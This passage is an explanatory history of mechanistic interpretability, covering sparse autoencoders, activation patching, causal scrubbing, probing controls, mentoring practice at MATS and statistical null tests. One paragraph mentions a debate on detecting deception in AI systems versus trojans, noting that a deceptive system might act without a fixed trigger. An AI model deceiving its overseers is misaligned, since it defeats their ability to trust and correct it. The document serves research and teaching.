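Arora and colleagues also needed to separate the meanings that each vector mixed together. They used sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions such that every vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. They found about 2,000 directions, many of which corresponded to recognisable topics.

They credited the idea of using sparse coding on word vectors to earlier work, including Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. Faruqui's team turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, about 91 per cent of which were zero, by minimising

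Σ ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

Here xᵢ is the original vector of word i, aᵢ is its longer, sparse version, and D holds the directions. The first two terms serve the same purpose as the two parts of the SAE loss. The last term stops the directions from growing very long, which would let the sparse values shrink and so reduce the penalty. Anthropic's formula prevents this by multiplying each feature's value by the length of its direction.

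Faruqui and colleagues also checked whether people could make sense of the result. They showed three judges sets of five words. Four of the words scored highest on one number in the vector, and the fifth, the intruder, scored low. In the set "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges found the intruder 57 per cent of the time with the original vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20 per cent. This check is stricter than an author's own reading of a feature's top examples, because the judges could be wrong. But it still drew on the highest-scoring words, so it could not reveal what the lower scores meant.

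Sparse autoencoders also predate the newer community. For *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian and colleagues trained one on word vectors to make the vectors easier to interpret. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) credits the concept to lecture slides by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers on sparse representations published between 2018 and 2023.

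In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of researchers applied SAEs to the activations inside language models. The technique was old, and anyone who presented it as an invention of 2023 was wrong, but this use extended it. In the earlier work, a word has one vector wherever it appears, but activations depend on all the preceding text, so a feature can represent something that no single word expresses. Researchers can also switch a feature off and see how the model's output changes, as Lindsey did. The earlier researchers had no equivalent test because a table of word vectors produces no text.

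### Activation patching

Activation patching is the critics' strongest example. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the text but set chosen neurons to the values they took when the text said "man". If the ratio rose, those neurons carried some of the information about gender. This is the same operation as swapping activations between the sentences about France and Italy.

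Vig and colleagues did the same with attention heads, changing "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Patching only ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had as large an effect as patching them all.

As a control, they also tested a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights. Replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" changed the ratio by only 0.12 on their scale, compared with 112 in the trained model, and the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. So training had produced both the stereotype and its concentration in a few heads.

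Nanda's 2022 guide nevertheless attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, published that year, which used it to locate and edit facts in a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, crediting 2020 work by Vig's team and by a Stanford group led by Atticus Geiger. They also point out that the guide classified activation patching, but not ROME itself, as mechanistic interpretability.

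Later researchers developed the method further. Path patching, for instance, replaces the information that travels along one connection between two parts of a model and leaves the other connections alone, which helps researchers work out how the parts of a circuit fit together. But the basic operation was not new, and one of the field's most widely read guides gave the wrong origin for it. Vig's team had also borrowed, from the statistics of cause and effect, but they cited the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose example they used to explain their method. In that example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease.

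### Causal scrubbing

Geiger's group later used such swaps to test complete explanations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher might suspect that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a location L₁, and then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copies the activations at L₁ from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and checks each output against the prediction.

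Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on a hard set of logic puzzles in English. A network based on the language model BERT solved 88 per cent of them, and its internal steps partly matched the logical procedure the researchers had used to label the puzzles. An older kind of network solved 46 per cent and showed no such match. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* reports that the group had used an early version of the method in 2020. It also concedes that, as Casper would have recognised, researchers still had to work out which explanations to test.

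In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing, the test that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later used on Casper's networks. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs in ways that should not change the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), it might use the activations at L₁ from a run on (2, 1, 9), whose first two numbers also add up to 3, so the answer should still be 6. The method is obviously similar to Geiger's, and a commenter on Casper's post suggested that it was another rediscovery. One of the developers replied that they had already known Geiger's work well but had forgotten to cite it, and that they considered their own method importantly different.

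Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, show that the differences between the methods can change whether an explanation is accepted. If an explanation claims only that every part of the network stores everything it receives, no two different inputs are equivalent, so causal scrubbing has nothing to swap and accepts the explanation automatically, while Geiger's method can reject it. In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter, because it can combine activations from more inputs at once. Garriga-Alonso had helped to develop causal scrubbing, so the group was not neutral. Even so, Jenner thought the choices that separate the methods were largely accidents of history, and that researchers could combine them in other ways.

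The developers knew about the earlier method, so "rediscovery" is the wrong word for this case, but the original post did not mention the method. Geiger (2025) later expressed causal scrubbing, activation patching, SAEs and the analysis used by Vig's team in one mathematical framework, which makes it easier to see what each adds.

### What a short reading list leaves out

Failing to credit earlier work mainly harms the people who did it, but missing its warnings harms the new research. For example, a researcher who trains a probe to detect nouns and finds that it is right 97 per cent of the time may conclude that the model represents the difference between nouns and other words. By 2019, NLP researchers had learned to distrust this conclusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained model.

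A probe can do well on random vectors because the probe itself learns. If every word has its own vector, even a random one, a powerful enough probe can memorise that the vector for "dog" goes with "noun" and the vector for "sing" goes with "verb". It will then label those words correctly in new sentences, although the vectors contain nothing about grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019 that they called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with meaningless labels. For a probe that separates nouns from verbs, it works like this:

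- Toss a coin for each word in the vocabulary to assign it to group A or group B. "Dog" might land in A, "table" in B, "run" in B and "sing" in A.
- Keep each word's group fixed, so that every "dog" in every sentence counts as A.
- Train a new probe to predict the group from the activations, and test it on new sentences containing the same words.

The model cannot have learned these groups, because the researcher invented them after its training. A probe can do better than chance only by memorising which word belongs to which group. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

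Suppose a large probe scores 97 per cent at telling nouns from verbs and 94 per cent on the coin-toss groups. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe might score 95 per cent on the real task and 60 per cent on the coin-toss groups, where guessing gives 50. Its selectivity is 35 points, which is much better evidence that the activations themselves separate nouns from verbs.

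Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Geiger and colleagues proved this with a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

Both problems persist. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that recent work with linear probes and SAEs inherits many of the old criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal evidence. Casper gave the example of a 2022 method with a new name, "contrast consistent search", which uses a model's activations to detect when its statements are false. He thought it promising, but wrote that it was a form of probing and that the paper's discussion of related work did not engage with the research on probes. Someone who came to the subject through that paper, or through a guide that started in 2021, could easily publish a probe with 97 per cent accuracy without running a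 control task.

### Replies to the charge

Some readers of Casper's post rejected the idea that repeating earlier work is a fault. One commenter, who voted strongly against the post, thought that reframing and reinventing ideas was valuable and that Casper had not addressed the best case for it. Another wrote that starting from scratch, or even just renaming things, can help a field move forward. This commenter mentioned a running joke among academics that someone always complains you didn't cite their favourite paper. The commenter added that two people who publish on the same topic rarely do exactly the same technical work, and that nobody can read everything.

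Casper, who posts as scasper, agreed that two groups studying the same idea under different names is not necessarily bad. But he said the terminology had confused and limited him personally, and he asked what anyone had gained from having separate words for entanglement and superposition. The commenter answered that Casper had to prove the harm, ideally by naming a paper that claimed as new something others had already published. Of the four cases above, activation patching comes closest to meeting that demand, although the error was in a guide's account of where the method came from.

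Reframing can be useful. Thinking of SAEs as a tool for taking a working model apart led to experiments that nobody had run on word vectors. That shows the value of the new work, but it doesn't justify leaving out the earlier work. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that they had borrowed sparse coding from neuroscience and image processing, and this did not weaken their work.

A better objection is that Casper overstated some of his parallels. He argued that explaining a network's mechanism was much like program synthesis, which means automatically generating a program from a description of what it should do. One commenter found this possible but far from obvious, and thought it much too strong to call mechanistic interpretability a reinvention of that field. Casper also said that finding deception in an AI system was almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan. Commenters answered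 that a trojan is activated by a particular trigger, whereas a deceptive system might draw on its understanding of the world more gradually. Casper accepted that this was a real difference and promised to add it to his discussion. These two comparisons are looser than the four cases above, and a reader could reject them and still think the community should have read more.

The word "mechanistic" also had a legitimate purpose at first. Olah has explained more than once that it was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability research on images and were losing credibility. The word no longer made a clear distinction when the community moved to language, where researchers were already studying neurons and attention heads and using probes. In 2024 Andreas wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly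 in the authors' "social network".

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, records the further defence that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older methods had. Induction heads are good evidence for this. NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, but the Anthropic team explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the discovery excited the older community too.

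They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. The new community brought grants, energy and many young researchers. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Many NLP researchers responded by adopting the label for their own work. The growth brought the older community more readers, but many of the new authors had not read its papers.

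### How the two groups came together

By 2024 researchers from both sides were organising events together. Geiger and Mor Geva, who had both worked on language models in academia, helped organise that year's ICML workshop with Nanda and Lawrence Chan, the lead author of causal scrubbing. Geiger, Geva and David Bau, another academic, joined Nanda and Casper as co-authors of the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues. Experienced NLP researchers had by then become regular speakers at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and BlackboxNLP had held a panel on the subject in 2023.

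Publication habits changed more slowly. Saphra and Wiegreffe found in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability researchers were submitting to the large machine-learning conferences but still seldom to NLP venues, and Nanda conceded the point. The two groups also had somewhat different interests, with NLP researchers making more use of linguistics and formal language theory and the newer community paying more attention to how abilities emerge during training.

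Reviews of the field now cover the older work. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes the dispute and concludes that it led both communities to re-examine and combine their methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, traces the subject back through studies of image and language networks in the 2010s to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. It gives beginners a history 35 years longer than the one in the guides that Saphra and Wiegreffe criticised.

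## The mentors' answer: start quickly, then try to prove yourself wrong

Casper had complained that people in AI safety urged junior researchers to start projects before they had read much. Nanda gives similar advice. He runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and by August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. In a long guide for beginners, last updated in September 2025, he tells them to learn the bare minimum quickly and pick up the rest by doing research. He also tells them to assume that whatever they find is false.

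### The case for learning by doing

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. A bug in an experiment usually shows up within minutes or hours. A decision about which experiment to run next may take weeks to prove right or wrong, and a choice of research question may take months. Beginners can practise the quick skills many times in their first few weeks. For the slow ones, he advises them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

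Nanda thinks that people who read for months before writing any code have the order backwards. He argues that a project shows learners which gaps in their knowledge matter and gives their reading a purpose. For example, a warning about badly designed probes means more to someone whose own probe has just failed. The usual alternative, a doctorate, takes four to six years and depends heavily on the supervisor. Nanda adds that academic pressure to publish can discourage people from admitting the limits of their work. He has no doctorate and says this makes him somewhat biased.

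The strongest version of the argument is that people become rigorous by making mistakes and discovering them. A newcomer who spends three days on a false idea has lost little and has seen firsthand how convincing a false result can look. A field that required rigor before entry would turn away people who could have learned it, and would probably rely on credentials to judge who already had it.

Nanda counts spotting subtle interpretability illusions among the skills that are slow to learn, which is the main difficulty with his advice. He also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad idea. Beginners who follow his advice will therefore make convincing mistakes, as he expects. His safeguard is to treat early projects as throwaway work that doesn't need to be published. Since the critics' complaints concern published work, the two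 positions conflict mainly when beginners publish too soon.

### Three stages of training

The first stage takes at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners build a small transformer from scratch and study four techniques: activation patching, linear probes, SAEs, and reading the inputs that most activate a neuron or feature. Nanda's test is whether they can code each technique on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small, with as much help as they like, and correctly explain its core. He also asks them to read at least one paper closely enough to summarise it and explain its motivation. They can skim other papers.

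Much of the practical training comes from ARENA, a course whose interpretability tutorials Callum McDougall wrote. Learners code a transformer, then use standard software to inspect and patch a model's activations. A later chapter covers SAEs, which Nanda wants beginners to learn to use but not to train. He tells them to use an AI model only as a tutor during the course and never to paste in its code. McDougall's exercises come with solutions, so learners can see where they went wrong. Nanda uses the second stage to prepare people for real research, where they have no solutions to check against.

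Nanda suggests that newcomers spend two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each. The projects don't have to be original or written up. One option is to take a published probe that separates true statements from false ones, rebuild it on a newer model, and try to break it. Newcomers need no plan early in a project. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes and trying another approach after two hours without learning anything. Once they have a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, then turn the best objections into experiments. He also recommends keeping a running list of what they believe, with the experiments behind each belief, and spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what went wrong.

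In the third stage, learners work in sprints of one or two weeks. By default they drop the project at the end of each sprint, and they extend it into a longer project only if it is going very well. They now have to know the related work, compare their methods with good alternatives and write for an audience. Nanda encourages them to publish, because he considers public research a newcomer's best credential. He thinks people generally overestimate how good a project must be before it is worth posting as a preprint or submitting to a workshop.

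Someone who keeps to this schedule could publish a first result after about seven to ten weeks of full-time work. That is early for someone who still lacks a skill that Nanda calls slow to learn. A good mentor can compensate by checking the newcomer's results for illusions, and Nanda advises everyone to find a mentor. Those without one have to rely on the written rules.

### Rules for evidence

The basic rule is to treat every result as false until serious attempts to disprove it have failed. Nanda is most suspicious of exciting results, because most true findings are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. Suppose a group of beginners has 100 apparent findings, half of them true. If 5 of the 50 true findings and 20 of the 50 false ones are exciting, then only 5 of the 25 exciting findings (20 per cent) are true, compared with 45 of the 75 dull ones (60 per cent).

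Several rules address the complaint about selected examples. Authors should publish some randomly chosen examples next to the ones they discuss, in an appendix if space is short, along with random samples of their data so that readers can check it. They should also record which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards, because a correct prediction is better evidence. They should read their data themselves. Nanda finds that it is often quite bad, and that noticing the flaws can be most of the work.

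A new method has to beat whatever people would otherwise use. One popular technique adds a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anyone who recommends a steering vector should show that it works better than rewriting the model's instructions, and should put equal effort into tuning each. If a method has several parts, its developers should remove each one in turn to see whether it matters. Nanda's example is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it depended on a meaningful direction, but later researchers found that a random one worked just as well, provided it was large enough to disrupt the model.

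He also warns that novices overlook dull explanations. A newcomer may find that disabling an early layer ruins the model's answer to a particular question, and build a theory about how that layer relates to that question, when disabling the layer would ruin the model's output on any input.

Nanda encourages beginners to use AI heavily for coding, but if AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting that code by hand before publishing, in case the original contained a bug. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), he asks for a few compelling experiments, described in enough detail for others to repeat, instead of many vaguely relevant ones.

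He tells people not to stretch weak evidence into a positive result. He often thinks well of people who publish careful negative findings and poorly of those who exaggerate weak positive ones. He partly agrees with Casper about earlier work. He says repeating it by accident is a common mistake, and that newcomers have much less excuse now that AI can search the literature for them. But he tells them not to trust the papers they find, even if a well-known researcher is a co-author. He is sure that at least one paper he co-wrote in the previous year or two is "substantially false".

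### The rules applied to an invented project

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a small chatbot model represents a user's anger. The newcomer has an AI assistant write 200 angry and 200 calm messages to a shop, along with the code for the experiment. Using half of each set, the newcomer finds a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on calm messages from its average on angry ones. The other 200 messages form two distinct clusters when scored along this direction, and a cut-off between the clusters classifies 98 per cent of the messages correctly. The newcomer drafts a post called "Language models know when you are angry".

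Before publishing, the newcomer spends five minutes listing ways the claim could be wrong. The direction might track exclamation marks, rude words or the length of the message. The code might have a bug. The model might represent anger but never use the information.

The newcomer then reads the messages. Of the 100 angry ones in the test half, 91 contain an exclamation mark or a word in capitals, compared with 4 of the 100 calm ones. A simple rule based on those two features classifies 187 of the 200 correctly, or 93.5 per cent, without a neural network. The newcomer also rewrites the code by hand and discovers that the AI's version had used some of the test messages to compute the direction. With that mistake fixed, the direction classifies 190 correctly, only three more than the simple rule.

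Next the newcomer writes down a prediction that, if the direction tracks anger, it should still be right at least 90 per cent of the time on messages without punctuation or capitals. The newcomer collects 200 real complaints and ordinary enquiries, removes the punctuation and capitals, and tests the direction on them. It classifies 148 correctly, or 74 per cent. A baseline list of fifty negative words gets 142 right, or 71 per cent, and the difference of six messages could easily be chance. The newcomer picks twenty messages at random for an appendix, and several turn out to be sarcastic complaints that the direction scored as calm.

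In the revised post, the newcomer claims that a direction computed from AI-written messages mostly tracked punctuation, and that without punctuation it was not clearly better than a list of words. The newcomer makes no claim about whether the model uses the direction, having never tested that. The model may still represent anger in some other way. All this work would fit into a five-day project, and most of it needed no advanced technique.

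### Fads

A newcomer can follow all these rules and still spend months on a question that no longer interests anyone. By a fad, Nanda means a topic that many researchers take up for about a year and then drop, after some progress, once its limits become clear. People who learn the subject from older papers may not realise that this has happened. He names three:

- Small models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic. He cites his own work on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. He thinks the field already knows that such models are sometimes interpretable, and doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real models.
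- Finding a circuit for its own sake. Once researchers had located the parts of a model responsible for a task, they often had nowhere to go next, because the individual parts had no single clear meaning. He still teaches activation patching, but wants a circuit to reveal something deeper about the model.
- Incremental papers on sparse autoencoders. These make small changes to the design, or apply an SAE to some task just to see what happens. Nanda admits that he was involved in several such papers, and says that SAEs were not the breakthrough he had hoped for.

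He makes exceptions for substantially different designs and for SAEs used as one tool among several, especially when researchers don't know what they are looking for. He also excuses beginners in the second stage, who are practising and don't need to worry about novelty.

Nanda's own recommendations pointed newcomers towards all three fads. His 2022 list of problems had whole categories on algorithmic tasks and on circuits in small language models. In July 2024 he called SAEs one of the more interesting areas at the time. Fourteen months later he wrote that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental work on them. Beginners who choose topics from a mentor's list can therefore end up working on a subject just as experts are leaving it. His list of fads helps with choosing topics, but it doesn't show which papers to believe, because a fad can also produce correct results.

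### How the advice changed

Nanda's early writing for beginners was mostly meant to reassure them. Nanda and Smith told readers that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. In *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk about the 2022 list, Nanda said his main goal was to excite people about the subject. For a weekend event in January 2023, he wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which explained how to "speedrun" to something that might be useful. StefanHex took the same tone in a tutorial from the winter 2022 round of MATS, offering to get readers doing practical research on transformers in a single weekend.

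But as early as December 2022, in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda told beginners to attack their own hypotheses aggressively. He thought their most common mistake was inventing elaborate explanations for things that had simple ones. He advised them to check whether a behaviour could come from a few basic operations already known from tiny models, such as copying a word or predicting the next word from the current one. He also suggested making many small edits to the input to see which ones broke the behaviour. When reading a paper, he said, they should ask which parts looked most cherry-picked.

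He also called for "hackathon vibes", meaning quick, unprincipled experiments to see whether anything interesting happened. He accepted rough methods as long as beginners did not rely on any one of them. If several methods supported the same conclusion and did not share a flaw, he thought they could together be fairly strong evidence.

In his 2025 guide, he asked beginners to compare a method with a baseline, publish random examples, record predictions and get the statistics right, none of which he had asked for in the 2022 guide. He also expected them to know the literature well enough to avoid repeating it, whereas in 2022 he had told readers that there were "not that many" papers in the field. His goal had changed too, because he had come to think that fully reverse-engineering a model was "basically doomed" and wanted research that was useful in practice.

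The newer rules closely match what Casper and others had been asking for, although Nanda does not credit them with the change. People who learned the subject from his 2022 guide got the general warning about fooling themselves, but few of the specific checks.

### Selection and supervision

Nanda has his own admissions process within MATS. His August 2025 call for applications asked people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. He wanted a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and listed scepticism and truth-seeking among the qualities he valued. Applicants could use AI for code and prose, but he warned he would reject anything that read like careless AI writing.

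Nanda planned to admit about 32 applicants to a paid five-week online phase. After three part-time weeks of preparation, they would work full-time in pairs on a research project for two weeks. Nanda would then choose about eight people, largely based on those projects, for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. Each pair would meet with him for 90 minutes a week while writing a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on the DMANET mailing list, shows that he kept the five-week phase for about 32 people in the next round.

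In weekly meetings, Nanda suggests other explanations for a result, points out earlier work, and helps pairs design an experiment that would settle the question. He thinks one of the most valuable things he does is press people to abandon failing projects.

He tells beginners not to worry about quality at first, but the people he accepts have already shown some rigor in their applications.

Other mentors set different standards. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, who has also mentored for MATS, gives a weighted list of what strong collaborators tend to do well, but says it does not cover interpretability. MATS applicants for experimental work now take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they reach mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS participants had to write a research plan, which former participants graded, and present their findings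 to an audience.

Testing for the right qualities is hard. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), an unsigned set of analyses based on the programme's records, examined a standard programming test over three rounds. High scores made applicants more likely to get in, but the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Only admitted applicants were rated, which narrows the range of scores and can hide a real relationship.

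### Does the training work?

Nanda's record is strong by the usual academic measures. By August 2025 he had supervised more than 30 papers by MATS participants and 15 at top conferences. Five of the eight people in one recent group had little interpretability experience when they started. Seven former participants were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Newcomers can learn within months to produce work that reviewers accept, at least with close supervision.

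*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people from the programme's first four rounds, covering all research areas, not only interpretability. Of those surveyed, 72 (46 per cent) replied, and people with successful careers may have been more willing to answer. Among respondents, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. Asked how MATS had affected their publications, 78 per cent said the work possibly or probably would not have happened without it. Only 8 per cent said MATS had made the work's quality "much higher". Some others reported a smaller improvement, but the published summary does not say how many. Respondents therefore credited MATS more often with helping them publish at all than with greatly improving what they published.

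Publication records show a similar pattern. According to *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the 2026 analysis, 146 of the 199 people (73 per cent) whose last round was between 5.0 and 7.1 had at least one publication. In round 9.0 the figure was 12 of 87, but those people had only had about six months to publish.

Not all of this is due to the programme, because it chooses people who are likely to publish anyway. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants. The 2026 analysis also used application data to predict which participants would publish. Given one person who published and one who did not, its statistical model ranked the one who published higher about 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same small groups used to build it.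 Still, they suggest that some of the difference between participants existed before they arrived.

*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive rounds. The rest could reflect the training, the project, the match between mentor and participant, or noise in the ratings, so it does not measure how much people learned.

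Nanda's choices also differ from the programme's. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of 23 people who had trained with him failed the central screening for summer 2026, yet at least one mentor listed 8 of those 14 as preferred candidates. That mentor may have been Nanda, so this shows that he looks for different things, not that he chooses better. A stronger test would compare people who narrowly got into his research phase with people who narrowly missed it, and have outsiders check how many of each group's claims held up, which publication counts and mentors' ratings cannot show.

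The promise of a paper in twelve weeks is also hard to reconcile with the advice to drop most projects. Twelve weeks allows six to twelve sprints, some of which go to writing. A pair that abandons its third idea in week eight has followed Nanda's advice but has little time left to produce a paper. Participants also have strong reasons to want a paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, over 60 per cent of them named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

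Extensions relieve some of this pressure. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 75 per cent of participants continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page puts the acceptance rate for those who apply to continue at roughly 80 per cent. Nanda's participants often take 3 to 12 extra months to finish their paper, and some publish a second. Newcomers working alone on savings or a short grant don't have these extensions or a supervisor to tell them when a result is wrong.

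## Statistical tests and the reliability of circuit explanations

Newcomers can run statistical tests without a supervisor, and several critics think the whole field should run them routinely. Leavitt and Morcos made an early version of this argument in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They thought interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition, because a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network even if it shows nothing about how the network works. They wanted researchers to keep their intuitions but turn each one into a claim that an experiment could prove wrong.

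Their example concerned neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of a network is untestable, because nobody can say what would count against it. The claim that they exist is testable but weak, since they could exist without mattering. A better claim is that disabling them makes the network less accurate. The strongest version predicts that disabling a curve neuron will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the reduction will be larger for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network represents curves across many neurons, in which case removing a direction in its activations should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron.

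Untested intuitions had already misled people. In 2017 researchers reported a neuron in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative. When others disabled this "sentiment neuron" two years later, the network still detected sentiment almost as well.

### Chance findings

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, along with some harder ones.

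Suppose a researcher looks for neurons linked to anger in a network with 10,000 neurons, none of which has anything to do with anger. For each neuron, the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. If the researcher accepts every neuron with a p-value below 0.001, each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false hit, so about ten neurons will pass:

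10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Across 10,000 neurons, the chance of at least one false hit is above 99.99 per cent. A post about the best three could look convincing, especially if its author doesn't mention the other 9,997.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit below 5 per cent across 10,000 tests, the researcher would accept only p-values below 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. This threshold will also reject some real but weak links. A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes can instead compare the number of hits with the number expected by chance. At a threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce about ten hits in 10,000 tests, so if 200 neurons pass, perhaps ten are false, but if only 12 pass, most of them probably are.

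*The Dead Salmons* includes a demonstration on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised each layer's activations as a set of scores, and tested whether each score correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they did not expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction. A probe trained on the same network also did better than guessing, and correcting for the number of tests would not remove that result.

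### Null controls

The probe succeeded because a network with random weights still passes on information about its input. If a review contains the word "terrible", some trace of that word remains in the activations, and a probe can learn to use it. The signal is real, but only a null control can show that training did not create it.

The best-known null control comes from a 2018 study of saliency maps by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. Hendrycks and Hiscott later listed these highlighted images among the field's failures. According to Leavitt and Morcos, many of the methods produced nearly identical maps whether a network had its trained weights, random weights, or weights learned from shuffled labels, where a picture of a cat might be labelled "lorry". Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network, and its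 output often looked very similar to the saliency maps. People found the maps persuasive because they highlighted the outlines of objects, which people also notice.

*The Dead Salmons* turns this kind of check into a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and then on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

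p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

For example, if a probe is 90 per cent accurate on the trained network and at least as accurate on 3 of 100 random copies, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if the probe is less accurate on all of them than on the trained network.

The authors applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each:

- Sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
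- Parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word.
- The latitude and longitude of named places, in a small model called Pythia-160m. The model's word representations already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. By the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

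The evidence therefore supports only a weaker claim about geography. The trained layers add some information about where places are, but most of what the probe reads was there from the start. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited all of it to the layers.

Other researchers have found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in random networks. The choice of control also matters, because randomising every weight shows whether training mattered at all, while randomising only the later layers shows whether those layers added anything. Many of these controls take little compute, and some need at most one run of the model.

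### The patching score

Researchers who study circuits usually rely on activation patching and often report the result as a percentage. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" and should complete it with "Mary".

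A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The result of each run is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher needs three runs: a clean run on the original sentence, a corrupted run on a sentence with different names, and a patched run, which uses the corrupted sentence but restores one activation from the clean run. The patching score is

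recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −1 and the patched run 2, the recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75 per cent. Restoring that one activation brings back three-quarters of the model's preference for "Mary".

The percentage depends on choices that readers may not notice. With a different corrupted sentence, the model might still slightly favour "Mary" and give 1 instead of −1. If the patched run again gives 2, recovery is only 50 per cent. The unit of measurement also matters. If the researcher uses the original three runs but measures the probability of "Mary", treating the two names as the only options, the results become 95, 27 and 88 per cent, and recovery rises to about 90 per cent. If the researcher only counts whether the model prefers the right name, recovery is 100 per cent. The same three runs can therefore be correctly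 reported as showing 75, 90 or 100 per cent recovery.

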